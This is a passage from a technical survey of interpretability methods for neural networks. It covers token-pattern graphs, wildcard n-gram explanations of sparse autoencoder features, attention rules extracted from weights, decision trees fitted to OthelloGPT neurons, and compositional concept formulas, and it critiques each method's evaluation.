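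Components are also easier to compare automatically by their graphs than by their labels, because one behaviour can be labelled in many ways. Foote and colleagues measured the overlap in firing tokens and in context tokens for every pair of neurons, about 170 million pairs. In 60 pairs, both overlaps were above 90%. One pair had identical graphs, although the neurons were in layers 1 and 4. The model may spread one feature over several neurons, or it may have learned spare copies because some training methods switch off neurons at random. Switching off one neuron to remove an unwanted behaviour may therefore fail, since another neuron may keep the behaviour going. The comparison uses only the sets of tokens, though, so two neurons that need the same tokens in different combinations would also count as similar.

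Finally, a neuron with several unrelated meanings often has a graph with disconnected pieces. One example has three pieces, for variations on the Dutch phrase "de betrokken", the English "a fun, over the top" and the Swedish "kollegers berättigade". A single sentence about this neuron would probably cover only one of these or be too vague to be useful. However, separate pieces show only that the phrases share no tokens. A neuron that responds to one idea in three languages would also have a graph in three pieces, so a person still has to decide whether the meanings differ. Foote and colleagues say that using the pieces to identify neurons with several meanings needs more experiments.

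### OpenAI's version with wildcards

A year later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI adapted N2G to test sparse autoencoders in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They wanted to know whether features have explanations that are both broad enough and narrow enough. They considered existing scores for labels unsuitable because these depend too much on recall. For example, if a feature fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", a label that covers every "stop" gets a high score because it includes all of these cases, despite its many false positives. They expected this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

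Measuring a label's precision requires checking many places where the label predicts firing, which was extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator. Matching token patterns against a text takes almost no compute, so Gao and colleagues accepted a format that can express much less than English.

Their descriptions are n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens, with wildcards in some positions. They shorten each activating passage as the original N2G does, then replace each token with a padding token. If the feature still fires, that position becomes a wildcard. They also put a padding token in front of the sequence to test whether the feature depends on position in the text. For the invented feature, the third passage would become "9:00 * p.m.", where the asterisk stands for any token.

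The patterns come from up to 16 activating examples chosen at random, and recall is measured on another 16. This is a fairer test than selecting the strongest examples, as Foote and colleagues do, because it includes weak and moderate activations.

Results vary widely between features. For a feature whose sample passages contain "pranks", "Prankster" and "Puns", the patterns have a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For another that fires in dates, times and serial numbers, they have a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Strings of digits rarely repeat exactly, which probably explains at least the low recall.

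Gao and colleagues mainly used the scores to compare autoencoders. Token patterns fitted features better in larger dictionaries, in earlier layers of GPT-2 small, and when fewer features were active on each token. They also compared TopK autoencoders, which keep only the K largest activations, with an older design that keeps every positive value and penalises their sum. With TopK, recall was more than 1.5 times as high and precision fell by less than a tenth. They take this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious activations.

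The one exception was a dictionary of 2,048 features with 512 active on every token, but its high score is misleading. A feature in this dictionary is active on a quarter of all tokens on average, and many are active far more often, so almost any pattern predicts such a feature correctly most of the time.

Yes-or-no scores also ignore the size of an activation, so Gao and colleagues added a replacement test. They took the patterns' predicted values, put them in place of the real feature activations in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and measured how well the model still predicted text. The stored values can be on the wrong scale, so they multiplied each prediction s by a constant c. If a is the real activation and E denotes an average over training tokens, the constant that minimises the squared error E[(a − cs)²] satisfies E[s(a − cs)] = 0, which gives

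c = E[sa] / E[s²].

The model did better with these simulated features than with a baseline limited to pairs of adjacent tokens, and better still when the features came from larger and sparser dictionaries. The test penalises misses and false alarms by how much they worsen the model's predictions, so researchers don't have to choose how to weigh recall against precision. Still, Gao and colleagues write that N2G is "only able to capture very simple patterns", and they call for richer descriptions that also take little compute to run.

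### Token graphs in 2026

Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, draw a different kind of graph, whose nodes are the 30 tokens that occur most often near a feature's strong activations. A line joins two tokens that appear near each other at least three times. These graphs are used to group similar features and do not predict activations. The researchers sorted 2,048 features of GPT-2 Small into ten clusters and checked whether the features in each cluster responded mostly to the same type of token, such as letters or punctuation. On average, 76.0% of features matched the majority type of their cluster. Simple token counts were again hard to beat, since clusters based on a plain count of each feature's tokens reached 85.4%. This comparison favours the count, because the types come from a feature's most frequent tokens. The text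 was also artificial, with about 79,000 tokens generated from templates.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, use N2G itself. Their autoencoder produces one set of features for each step in a written solution rather than for each token. They trained three versions with different limits on total activation. With the loosest limit, N2G's patterns reached an F1 of 0.79 on school mathematics problems and 0.76 on programming tasks. With the tightest, F1 fell to 0.53 and 0.37. They conclude that a tight limit makes single features combine several concepts. Results on a second set of mathematics problems fit this conclusion less well, since F1 was 0.73 with the loosest limit, 0.57 with the middle one and 0.64 with the tightest.

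This trend is the reverse of what Gao and colleagues found, and frequently active features may partly explain the difference. In the version with the loosest limit, 29% of the features are active on a typical step of the school problems. The sets of active features in different steps have an IoU of 0.67, so many features must be active on most steps. A pattern that matches nearly every step would score well on those features. Comparing the patterns with a lookup table or a rule that always predicts firing would show how much of the 0.79 comes from this, but Yang and colleagues report neither baseline.

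They then had Gemini 3 Pro turn the patterns into labels of three to six words and grouped the labels by topic. On the school problems, 40% of the features from Llama-3.2-1B concerned reasoning, compared with 20% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, another small model. These percentages are based on the labels, but the F1 scores apply only to the patterns from which the labels were made.

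## Extracting attention rules from the weights

Displays and token-pattern graphs both start from text on which a component fires, so neither can easily reveal a word that stops the component from firing. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model's weights instead. The method uses them to calculate which earlier words an attention head attends to and how those words change its output. The results are written as rules, such as "fires on 'then' if 'If' came anywhere earlier".

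An attention head has no single activation, so Friedman and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of each head in GPT-2 small. They then looked for rules that predict when these output features fire.

### The value score and the attention score

For the current token t, a head computes a raw score s for each token i up to and including t. It then turns the raw scores into attention weights a, which add up to 1:

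s(t, i) = x_tᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_i

a(t, i) = exp(s(t, i)) / Σ_j exp(s(t, j))

Here x_t and x_i are the vectors of the two tokens, and W_Q and W_K are learned matrices. The head's output is y_t = Σ_i a(t, i) W_V x_i, where W_V is a third learned matrix. The autoencoder computes an output feature's activation by taking the dot product of y_t with the feature's encoder vector u and setting negative results to zero.

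The vectors that enter the head can also be split into features. Friedman and colleagues used an existing sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features, which writes each x_i as a sum of directions d_k, each multiplied by its activation f_k(x_i). Putting this sum into the formulas, and ignoring the autoencoder's small errors, gives

y_t · u = Σ_i Σ_k a(t, i) f_k(x_i) V(k), where V(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

s(t, i) = Σ_q Σ_k f_q(x_t) f_k(x_i) A(q, k), where A(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

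The value score V(k) measures how much input feature k raises the output feature when the head attends to a token that has k. The attention score A(q, k) measures how strongly a current token with feature q (the query feature) attends to a token with feature k (the key feature). Both scores are fixed numbers that can be calculated without running the model on any text.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested whether numbers calculated this way reflect what happens when Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models run. They used attention scores to pick out features that should focus a token's attention on a few targets, or attract attention from many tokens. Then they switched off each feature during a run and measured how much the attention changed. Depending on the test, the median effect was 43 to 2,161 times that of a comparable feature for focusing features, and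 9 to 37 times for attracting features. The weights can therefore be used to identify features that strongly influence attention, although the test covered only features with extreme scores.

### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

If a key feature's value score and its attention score with a query feature are both high and positive, they give a skip-gram rule. For example, one output feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small fires on "then" in passages like "If that's his attitude, then". The key feature for "If" has a value score of 0.139 and an attention score of 0.132 with the query feature for "then". The rule is "If … then", with a gap of any length between the two words. N2G's graphs can't represent such a gap (see "Building token-pattern graphs from activating examples").

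An absence rule arises when the attention score is high but the value score is negative. Another first-layer feature fires at the end of web addresses, following the rule ":// … com". It fires on "http://video.cnbc.com" but not on "http://twitter.com". The table gives the scores.

| Key feature | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| "twitter" | −0.007 | 0.097 |

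To see how "twitter" suppresses the feature, suppose all three input features have an activation of 10 on their tokens, and ignore every other token. Without "twitter", all the attention goes to "://", and the output feature's activation is 10 × 0.119 = 1.19. With "twitter", the raw scores are 10 × 10 × 0.079 = 7.9 for "://" and 9.7 for "twitter", which gives attention weights of about 14% and 86%. The activation falls to 0.14 × 1.19 − 0.86 × 0.07, or about 0.11.

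Almost all of this drop comes from the lost attention rather than the negative value score. With a value score of +0.007, "twitter" would still lower the activation to about 0.23. Friedman and colleagues count a feature as a distractor only if its value score is below zero, so they probably miss some words that suppress the activation.

Counting rules depend on how often a word occurs. A feature of another first-layer head fires on "games", and more strongly when the word has already appeared. In four of the passages that Friedman and colleagues show, the activation is 0.79 with four occurrences of "games", 0.63 with three, and 0.58 and 0.51 in the two passages with two.

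Since attention weights add up to 1, a head can count occurrences of a word only if the word competes with something else, such as a marker at the start of the text. If each "games" has a weight of 1 before normalisation and the marker has a weight of 2, then n occurrences together receive n/(n + 2) of the attention. This share rises from 1/3 for one occurrence to 2/3 for four, and each additional occurrence adds less. The four passages fit this account, but they also differ in length and topic. A better test would change only the number of occurrences.

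Counting can also arise when a skip-gram rule and an absence rule have opposite effects on the same feature. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a feature that promotes "English" after "speak". Toronto and Vancouver raise its activation, and Montreal lowers it. Suppose a text contains n cities that raise the feature, each with value score v, and m that lower it, each with value score −w. If all the cities receive equal attention and have equal activations, their total effect is proportional to (nv − mw)/(n + m). The feature fires when nv is greater than mw, so if v and w are equal, it fires when the raising cities outnumber the lowering ones. The paper describes an automatic search only for skip-gram and absence rules, and gives only a few examples of counting.

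### Choosing the rules for a feature

With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million possible pairs of query and key. Friedman and colleagues keep the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores, which leaves 10,000 pairs.

They then rank the pairs in one of two ways. The weight-based ranking sorts them by A(q, k) × V(k) and uses no text. The gradient-based ranking multiplies each attention score by a dummy variable m, set to 1, and sorts the pairs by how fast the output feature's activation would change if m changed slightly, averaged over a small set of training passages.

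The weight-based ranking can place pairs that never occur near the top. For the "If … then" feature, the second-ranked key is "Both", and two of its top query features are "pos69" and "pos81". These names presumably refer to positions in the text, and the passages in this experiment have only 64 tokens, so neither pair could occur. Such pairs have a gradient of zero and drop to the bottom of the gradient-based list.

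The description of an output feature joins the top-ranked rules with OR. It predicts that the output feature fires on a token if at least one rule matches. A rule matches when its query feature is active on that token and its key feature is active on the same token or an earlier one. The attention score and the value score must both be above zero.

Some lists of rules are short. The rule "If … then" alone explains most of what the first example feature does. Another first-layer feature responds to various contexts involving cars and needs many more rules. Its keys include "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck", and its queries include "cruise", "accelerate" and "sober", which is the top match for all three keys. Friedman and colleagues consider even this list fairly easy to understand, because each rule works independently of the others. A person would still want a summary label such as "driving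 words in text about vehicles".

Adding a rule to an OR of skip-gram rules can create new predictions but never remove one, so the OR can't express exceptions. If it includes the rule ":// … com", it will predict firing on "http://twitter.com" whatever other rules are added. As the list grows, recall therefore never falls, but precision may.

### The test on GPT-2 small

Friedman and colleagues tested skip-gram rules on 100 randomly chosen output features from each head. For each feature, they collected the 100 passages with the highest activations and 100 random passages with an activation of zero. They used half of each set for ranking and half for testing. The paper's appendix instead reports 150 of each, split evenly into training, validation and test sets. Either way, the test set had 50 passages of each kind. They used the rules to predict whether the feature was active at one position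 in each passage. This was the position with the highest activation if the feature fired in the passage, and a random token if it didn't.

Accuracy improves as the number of rules per feature increases from about ten to a thousand. The gradient-based ranking reaches a higher recall with fewer rules than the weight-based one, but its precision is lower. F1 is generally lower in higher layers, and features there need more rules. Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well, but they don't say what score counts as "well".

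This is an encouraging result for such a simple format, but the test is easy. Half of the test passages are firing ones, so a description that always predicts firing would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, which is the baseline for any F1 in the paper. When a description makes no positive predictions, its precision counts as 1, which inflates the average precision of short lists.

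The silent passages are also too different from the firing ones. For the "If … then" feature, a random token in a random passage will rarely be "then", so a rule that fires on every "then", with or without an earlier "If", would probably do almost as well. The test therefore barely checks the part of the rule that concerns attention. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours recall over precision for this reason. They don't compare the rules with a lookup table for the current token, which was a strong baseline for N2G.

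Precision would also be much lower on ordinary text, where firings are rare. A description that correctly predicts 80% of firings, but also predicts firing on 10% of the tokens where the feature doesn't fire, has a precision of 0.89 in this balanced test. Its precision would be only 0.07 if the feature fired on 1% of tokens.

The method can be applied to every feature because it doesn't need a language model to write labels. But the autoencoders for GPT-2 small's 144 heads contain about 295,000 output features in total, so extracting 100 rules for each would produce about 29 million rules.

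### How common absence rules are

To find absence rules, Friedman and colleagues take an output feature's strongest skip-gram pair and check whether another key feature has a higher attention score with the same query and a negative value score. They call such a key a distractor. The paper gives three different shares for features with a distractor:

- "Over a fourth" in the abstract refers to features in the first layer.
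- "Over a third" in the introduction refers to skip-gram features, and the context suggests that it also concerns the first layer.
- "The majority" in the results section refers to skip-gram features in all layers. A chart in the appendix shows that distractors become more common in higher layers, which explains why this share is the largest.

The shares in the abstract and the introduction could refer to the same number, such as 35%, or they could differ because some features have no skip-gram rule. It is unclear from the paper which is true, and the paper also defines the strongest pair in two slightly different ways.

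All three shares are based on the weights, and the criterion is easy to meet. The search chooses the main key for its high value score, so it isn't surprising that at least one of the other 24,575 input features attracts more attention and has a negative value score. This distractor may hardly ever occur in the relevant text. Among the passages Friedman and colleagues collected, 5% to 25% of those with the skip-gram pattern also contained the distractor, depending on the layer. The output feature was less active in these passages on average.

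Passages with "twitter" differ from other passages in many ways, so the distractor may not be what lowers the average. To test this, Friedman and colleagues ran an experiment on first-layer features. They found the word that activates each distractor most and put one or more copies of it in front of passages with the skip-gram pattern. The output feature's average activation fell as they added copies, but it stayed at roughly 0.3 or above. For a typical feature, the distractor weakens the response without switching it off, so "except when 'twitter' appears" would overstate the effect.

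The experiment also lacks a comparison with neutral words. Adding any word takes some attention away from the other words and moves those words to later positions, so distractors may not be the cause of part of the fall.

Activating examples can't reveal an absence rule because they don't contain the suppressing word, and random silent passages rarely contain it either. If one in 1,000 silent passages contained a Twitter address, a sample of 50 would include none 95% of the time. For the same reason, absence rules would hardly improve the scores in the test above, but Friedman and colleagues don't report whether they do.

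A similar difficulty arises in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which also splits raw attention scores into pairs of features, though for one prompt at a time. The method can list the pairs that lower a score as well as those that raise it, but researchers still have to pick out the important suppressing effects by hand. The search for distractors is cruder, but it is automatic and covers a feature's behaviour on any text.

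### Where a single pair of features is not enough

A rule contains one query feature and one key feature, whereas the raw score s(t, i) adds up the contributions of every pair of active features on the two tokens. If each token has 40 active features, the sum has 1,600 terms. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an "If" that comes long before "then". The features for the two words raise the score, but features for their positions might cancel the effect.

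Kamath and colleagues found several interacting pairs of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. When a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". A "Mary" feature on the current token interacts with a feature on "Sue" that marks it as the token after "Mary". Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. The model adds these contributions, whereas two rules joined by OR would predict firing whenever either pair is present, even if that pair alone is too weak.

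One possible remedy is to replace pairs of single features with larger units. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for small groups of directions in which queries and keys match, and finds interpretable groups in large language models. Another possible remedy, which Friedman and colleagues suggest for future work, is to train features that make short rules more accurate.

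*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports an encouraging result of this kind for neurons in a small model that writes stories. It uses crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that cover several layers at once. With ordinary training, the strongest feature supplied an average of 30% of a neuron's total input from features. A training penalty on the other features raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder still reconstructed the model's vectors almost as accurately. Nobody has yet shown that the same approach shortens attention rules.

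Friedman and colleagues also assume that the feature that attracts attention is the one that changes the output, but the two can differ. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, the text mentions "Aunt Sally", and Claude 3.5 Haiku later completes "Aunt" with "Sally". The head copies the "Sally" feature, but a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle helps to attract its attention. When the researchers removed this second feature from the attention calculation, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

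The procedure for GPT-2 small could easily miss such a rule because it first selects keys by value score. It would select "Sally" but might not select the feature for aunts' and uncles' names, and then no rule would include that feature.

Requiring the attention score to be above zero is also a problem, because adding the same constant to all of a token's raw scores leaves its attention weights unchanged. Only the differences between scores matter. Liu and Deng found that the average scores between features in Llama-3.1-8B were negative in almost every layer, yet each token's attention weights still sum to one. A pair with a negative score can therefore get the most attention if the other scores are lower, and a positive score can be outweighed by a higher one, as happens to ":// … com" when "twitter" appears.

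### Rules that refer to other features

In the first layer, each input vector comes from a single token and its position, so a person can read the features in a rule as words. In higher layers, earlier attention heads and neurons produce the input features. A rule there might be "feature 812 … feature 9,004", which a person can't interpret until both features have been described.

For a model made only of attention heads, Friedman and colleagues propose replacing each input feature with its own rules from the layer below. This produces longer patterns, such as "a … b … c", and the lists grow with every layer. GPT-2 small also has neurons between its attention layers, and leaving them out makes the descriptions approximate and incomplete. The paper doesn't measure how much this reduces accuracy.

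The features that matter most for attention may also be hard to put into words. Liu and Deng compared features that clearly correspond to particular tokens with those that don't. In Gemma-2, those without a clear token tended to have higher attention scores, although the two groups overlapped a lot. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the token features could score higher, so the problem may be smaller there.

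The test on GPT-2 small avoids all of this by using the real activations of the input features, so its scores for higher layers measure how well the rules work given those activations. They aren't comparable with the scores for labels or token graphs, which predict firing from the text alone. If a reader relied on descriptions of the query feature and the key feature that each had a recall of 0.8, they would recognise only 64% of the cases that the rule covers, assuming the misses were independent. Another approach is to write a program that predicts a head's attention directly from the text (see "Writing programs that predict a component's behaviour").

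## Fitting decision trees to neurons

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. Its output can depend on a "no" as well as a "yes", so it can express exceptions, unlike an OR of skip-gram rules. Researchers fit a separate tree to each component, using facts about the text or the game position to predict the component's activation. Someone has to supply these facts first, which is why the method has made the most progress in a board game.

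### A tree with two questions

This example reuses the invented feature that fires on "p.m." just after a clock time. The sentence "At 5:00 the p.m. crew prepares for shows at 6:00 p.m., 7:30 p.m. and 9:00 p.m." has 16 tokens, ignoring punctuation. The feature's activations are 6, 8 and 10 on the last three "p.m." tokens and 0 on every other token. A program can check whether each token is "p.m.", whether it is a clock time, and whether the previous token is a clock time.

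A regression tree is a decision tree that predicts a number. Before the tree has any questions, the best single prediction for every token is the mean activation, 1.5, and the squared errors add up to 164. For each possible question, the fitting program splits the tokens into a yes group and a no group and predicts each group's mean. It then keeps the question that gives the smallest total squared error.

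Asking whether the token is a clock time leaves an error of 152, compared with 56 for asking whether it is "p.m." The error is 56 because the four "p.m." tokens have activations of 0, 6, 8 and 10 and all the others have 0. The question about the previous token also leaves 56, so the choice between the two is arbitrary. Suppose the program picks "p.m."

The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group. Among the four "p.m." tokens, the question about the previous token separates the 0 from the 6, 8 and 10, whose mean is 8. The remaining squared error is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. R² rises from 0.66 after the first question to 0.95 (1 − 8/164) after the second.

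```
Is the token "p.m."?
├── no: predict 0
└── yes: is the previous token a clock time?
    ├── no: predict 0
    └── yes: predict 8
```

To turn the tree into a logical rule, a program first decides which end points, or leaves, count as "on". It joins the answers along each path to an "on" leaf with AND, then joins the paths with OR. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form. Here only one path leads to a high activation, so the rule is "the token is 'p.m.' AND the previous token is a clock time". If the feature also fired on "noon", the tree would need another question in its upper branch, and the rule would gain "OR the token is 'noon'".

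This rule also works for "10:15 p.m.", which the N2G trie missed. But the tree could only use the question about clock times because we had put it on the list.

### Rules in an Othello-playing network

In the board game Othello, a player places a piece on an empty square so that it traps a straight or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces between itself and another of the player's own pieces. The trapped pieces then change sides. OthelloGPT is a transformer, the same kind of network as a large language model, with 25 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. It was trained on sequences of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. Although it was never given the rules or shown a board, its internal vectors represent whether each square is empty, "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "theirs".

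Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked for the rules behind these abilities. In one of their examples, neuron 421 in layer 1 pushes the model towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if the last move was to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied. This is often right, because a move to A4 tends to capture pieces along the row. But the rule doesn't depend on whose pieces are on B4 and C4, so the neuron also fires when one of them is "mine". The rule still describes the neuron accurately when its output is wrong and later layers have to correct it.

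Lin and colleagues also listed the 1,036 patterns of pieces that can make a move legal, about 15 to 18 for each square. They found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for one square, with an F1 above 0.99 on 60,000 board positions. This search could only find neurons that respond to patterns on the list.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) replaced the list of patterns with simpler facts and let trees combine them. They used 320 yes-or-no facts: whether each of the 64 squares is "mine", "theirs" or empty (192 facts), which square the last move was on (64), and which squares it flipped (64). They fitted the trees on 6,000 games and allowed at most four questions on any path. They split a group only if it contained at least 100 positions, and each leaf had to contain at least 50. Since 6,000 games contain up to 360,000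 positions, a leaf can still capture a rare pattern.

The trees outperformed two simpler methods that used the same facts. The first was Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Lasso predicts with a weighted sum, which represents AND poorly. In the "p.m." example, the best unpenalized sum of the two useful facts predicts 6.9 for the real firings, but it also predicts 3.3 for the "p.m." in "the p.m. crew", and its R² is 0.79 instead of 0.95. The second method was RIPPER, an older program that learns lists of AND rules for yes-or-no targets. Singh and colleagues compared its F1 score with that of trees that predict only whether a neuron is "on", meaning above a tenth of its maximum activation.

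A tree might still rely on board facts that only correlate with the ones a neuron uses. To check this, the researchers used each neuron's input weights to identify which board facts it reads. The facts chosen by the trees matched these better than the facts chosen by either baseline.

In layer 5, the trees for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) reached an R² above 0.7. Layers 5 and 6 had the most such neurons. The cutoff is lenient, since a tree that just passes it leaves almost 30% of the variance unexplained. But a low R² doesn't show that a neuron has no rule, because the limit of four questions probably hides some neurons that do follow rules. Checking a line with three opposing pieces takes five questions, one for each square. A neuron that responds to either of two three-square patterns for the same move also needs five, because if the first pattern fails at its last square, the tree still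 has to check the other two squares of the second.

### Replacing and removing the neurons

Singh and colleagues then tested the trees inside the network. For neurons with an R² above 0.7, they replaced the real activations with the trees' predictions, first in a few layers and then in more, leaving out layer 7. The model still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. Because replacing neurons that do nothing would also leave accuracy intact, they also tried removing the same neurons or fixing them at their mean activations. Performance then fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. But the test left all the poorly described neurons unchanged, so it doesn't show that trees could replace a whole layer.

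A second experiment tested single rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers picked two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column, and randomly made one the target and the other the control. They set the neurons whose rules match the target pattern to zero. Then, using positions from 500 games, they measured how far the probability of the move fell in positions with only the target pattern and in positions with only the control.

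| The move's probability fell below | Target, all 60 squares | Control, all 60 squares | Target, 48 outer squares | Control, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |
| 5% of its original value | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The neurons clearly matter more for the patterns in their rules than for the controls. Over all squares, the ratios in the table are between 3 and 4, and the average fall in probability is not quite twice as large as for the controls. The abstract describes the effect as 5 to 10 times stronger, but this holds only for the two strictest thresholds on the squares outside the central 4×4 area.

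The absolute rates are small. Knocking out these neurons leaves the move with more than 1% of its original probability in about 94% of the target positions. That threshold is strict, since the move's logit has to fall by about 4.6 to reach it if the other logits stay the same. The average fall was 1.6, enough to cut the probability to about a fifth.

Some of the remaining probability may also be justified. The experiment excluded positions with the control pattern, but apparently not positions with one of the square's other patterns, where the model should still predict the move. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms, which is also likely. Lin and colleagues had already found that ablating one pattern neuron at a time in layers 3 to 6 lowers the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. Many neurons seem to contribute a little each, so an accurate rule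 for one of them explains only a small part of the model's decision.

A tree also doesn't describe what a neuron does when it fires. In layer 7, Lin and colleagues found neurons that detect the same kinds of patterns but lower the move's probability. Ablating them raised that probability by an average of 15%. Someone who read only the trees would think these neurons promote the move.

### Trees for features instead of neurons

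If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, its tree has to cover them all. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore fitted trees to dictionary features, using a smaller model for a 6×6 board. Some features came from sparse autoencoders and others from transcoders, which are similar networks that predict the output of a layer's neurons from its input. The list of facts grew to about 700 and included recent moves, the number of pieces and the stage of the game. Trees could be up to ten questions deep, but for each feature Zhang kept the shallowest one that reached an F1 of 0.99, if any did.

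The share of transcoder features that had a tree with an F1 above 0.99 fell from 58.1% in layer 0 to 1.8% in layer 5, the last layer. For autoencoder features, it fell from 35.8% to 6.8%. One of the layer 0 transcoder features above this threshold fires as long as nobody has played on either of two particular squares, a rule that a tree represents with two "no" answers.

Zhang takes the scores as evidence that the earlier trees stayed around an R² of 0.8 because the neurons were polysemantic. That is plausible, but the two studies used different models, tree sizes and measures. Zhang also computed F1 on samples with equal numbers of firing and silent positions, which overstates precision, as in the test of attention rules. A typical layer-0 transcoder feature fires on about 2.5% of positions, so a precision of 0.99 on the balanced samples would fall to about 0.72 on ordinary games.

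To find out why some trees fail, Zhang also fitted random forests, which combine the votes of 100 trees. Forests are more accurate than single trees but practically unreadable. If a forest succeeds where a single tree fails, the listed facts were sufficient and the tree was too simple. If both fail, the list probably lacks a fact that the feature depends on.

| Which reached an F1 above 0.9 | Transcoder features | Autoencoder features |
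|---|---|---|
| Both the tree and the forest | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Only the forest | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Neither | 13.1% | 20.0% |

Zhang concludes that the list of facts is the main bottleneck. The autoencoder results support this, but for transcoders the two kinds of failure are equally common. Many of the successful trees in layer 5 are also too deep for Zhang to consider understandable (see "Choosing the length of a description").

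### Where the facts come from

Othello is unusually convenient because the state of the 64 squares determines which moves are legal. Other inputs also come with usable facts, such as the columns in a table of data. *XNNTab* (2025) applies a rule learner to dictionary features of networks trained on such tables. This requires a threshold for which rows count as activating a feature, and no single threshold gave every feature a rule. The method therefore uses the threshold that produces the most rules, which is practical but makes the features look more rule-like than another threshold would.

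*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Others depend on remainders, digit patterns or whether the two numbers are equal. For each of the four operations, the researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one such rule. However, a match required an overlap of only 0.6 between the prompts that activate the neuron most and the prompts that fit the rule. The researchers also chose the types of rules after looking at the neurons' activations. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still uses these types of rules.

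Ordinary text has no comparable list. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* used several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token is in capitals or contains a digit, and added parts of speech and grammatical roles from the language software spaCy. It scored each test by the share of a neuron's variance that the test removes, which equals the R² of a tree with one question. In the "p.m." example, the first question would score 0.66.

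These tests found neurons for plurals, negation and verb forms. Applied to the previous token, they also found neurons that depend only on the word before. But many neurons respond to topics or places, and few automatic tests exist for those. The researchers instead used the source of each text and topics they had labelled by hand, which they say leaves many interpretable neurons unidentified. They also tested one fact at a time, so they couldn't find a neuron that depends on two facts together. The section "Combining concepts with logic and weights" covers methods that search for such combinations.

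A language model can also propose the facts. In the method of Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, it compares inputs on which the studied model succeeds and fails, and suggests facts such as "first operand divisible by 3". A rule learner then builds if-then rules from the most useful ones. The rules predict when ablating a neuron changes whether the model succeeds, which may be a small part of the cases where the neuron is active. (A neuron here is one entry of the vector that a layer's neurons jointly produce.)

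Sovrano and colleagues found 1,749 influential neurons across six combinations of model and task, including arithmetic. For 399 of them, or 23%, the rule reached a Matthews correlation of at least 0.70 on new cases. This measures how well predicted yes-or-no outcomes match actual ones, and 1 is perfect. The method removes much of the work of writing facts by hand but still needs a narrow task with a clear criterion for success.

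A tree could also make predictions from other components instead of a list of linguistic facts. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) reverses the direction, with a tree that uses which of a network's neurons are above their thresholds to predict the category the network should assign to an input. A tree could also predict one feature from the features in earlier layers, but a reader would then need descriptions of those features too, as with the attention rules for higher layers.

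## Combining concepts with logic and weights

Besides fitting decision trees, researchers have searched directly for a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", or a weighted sum, such as "6 × snow + 2 × dog". They developed these formats mainly for networks that classify photographs, because people have labelled the objects, scenes and colours in large collections of images. Almost all the evidence in this section therefore comes from vision models. The one language experiment used a small network of an older type than today's large language models.

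### From one concept to a formula

In most of these image networks, a neuron applies the same calculation at every position in a picture, so its activations form a map. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, sets a threshold for each neuron that its activations exceed on 0.5% of all pixels in an annotated dataset. It then compares these pixels with the pixels annotated as each concept and describes the neuron with the concept that has the highest intersection over union (IoU).

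A single concept is often too narrow to describe a neuron. For unit 106, the best match was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) combine concepts using AND, OR and NOT. Their formula for unit 106 joins "bullring" to pitches, courts and baseball fields, excludes football fields, and reaches an IoU of 0.17. The neuron apparently responds to most kinds of sports field.

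The 1,105 concepts on Mu and Andreas's list can form about 12 billion formulas of three concepts, too many to check one by one. They therefore used beam search, which first scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten, called the beam. The search then extends each formula in the beam with every other concept and every operator, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length.

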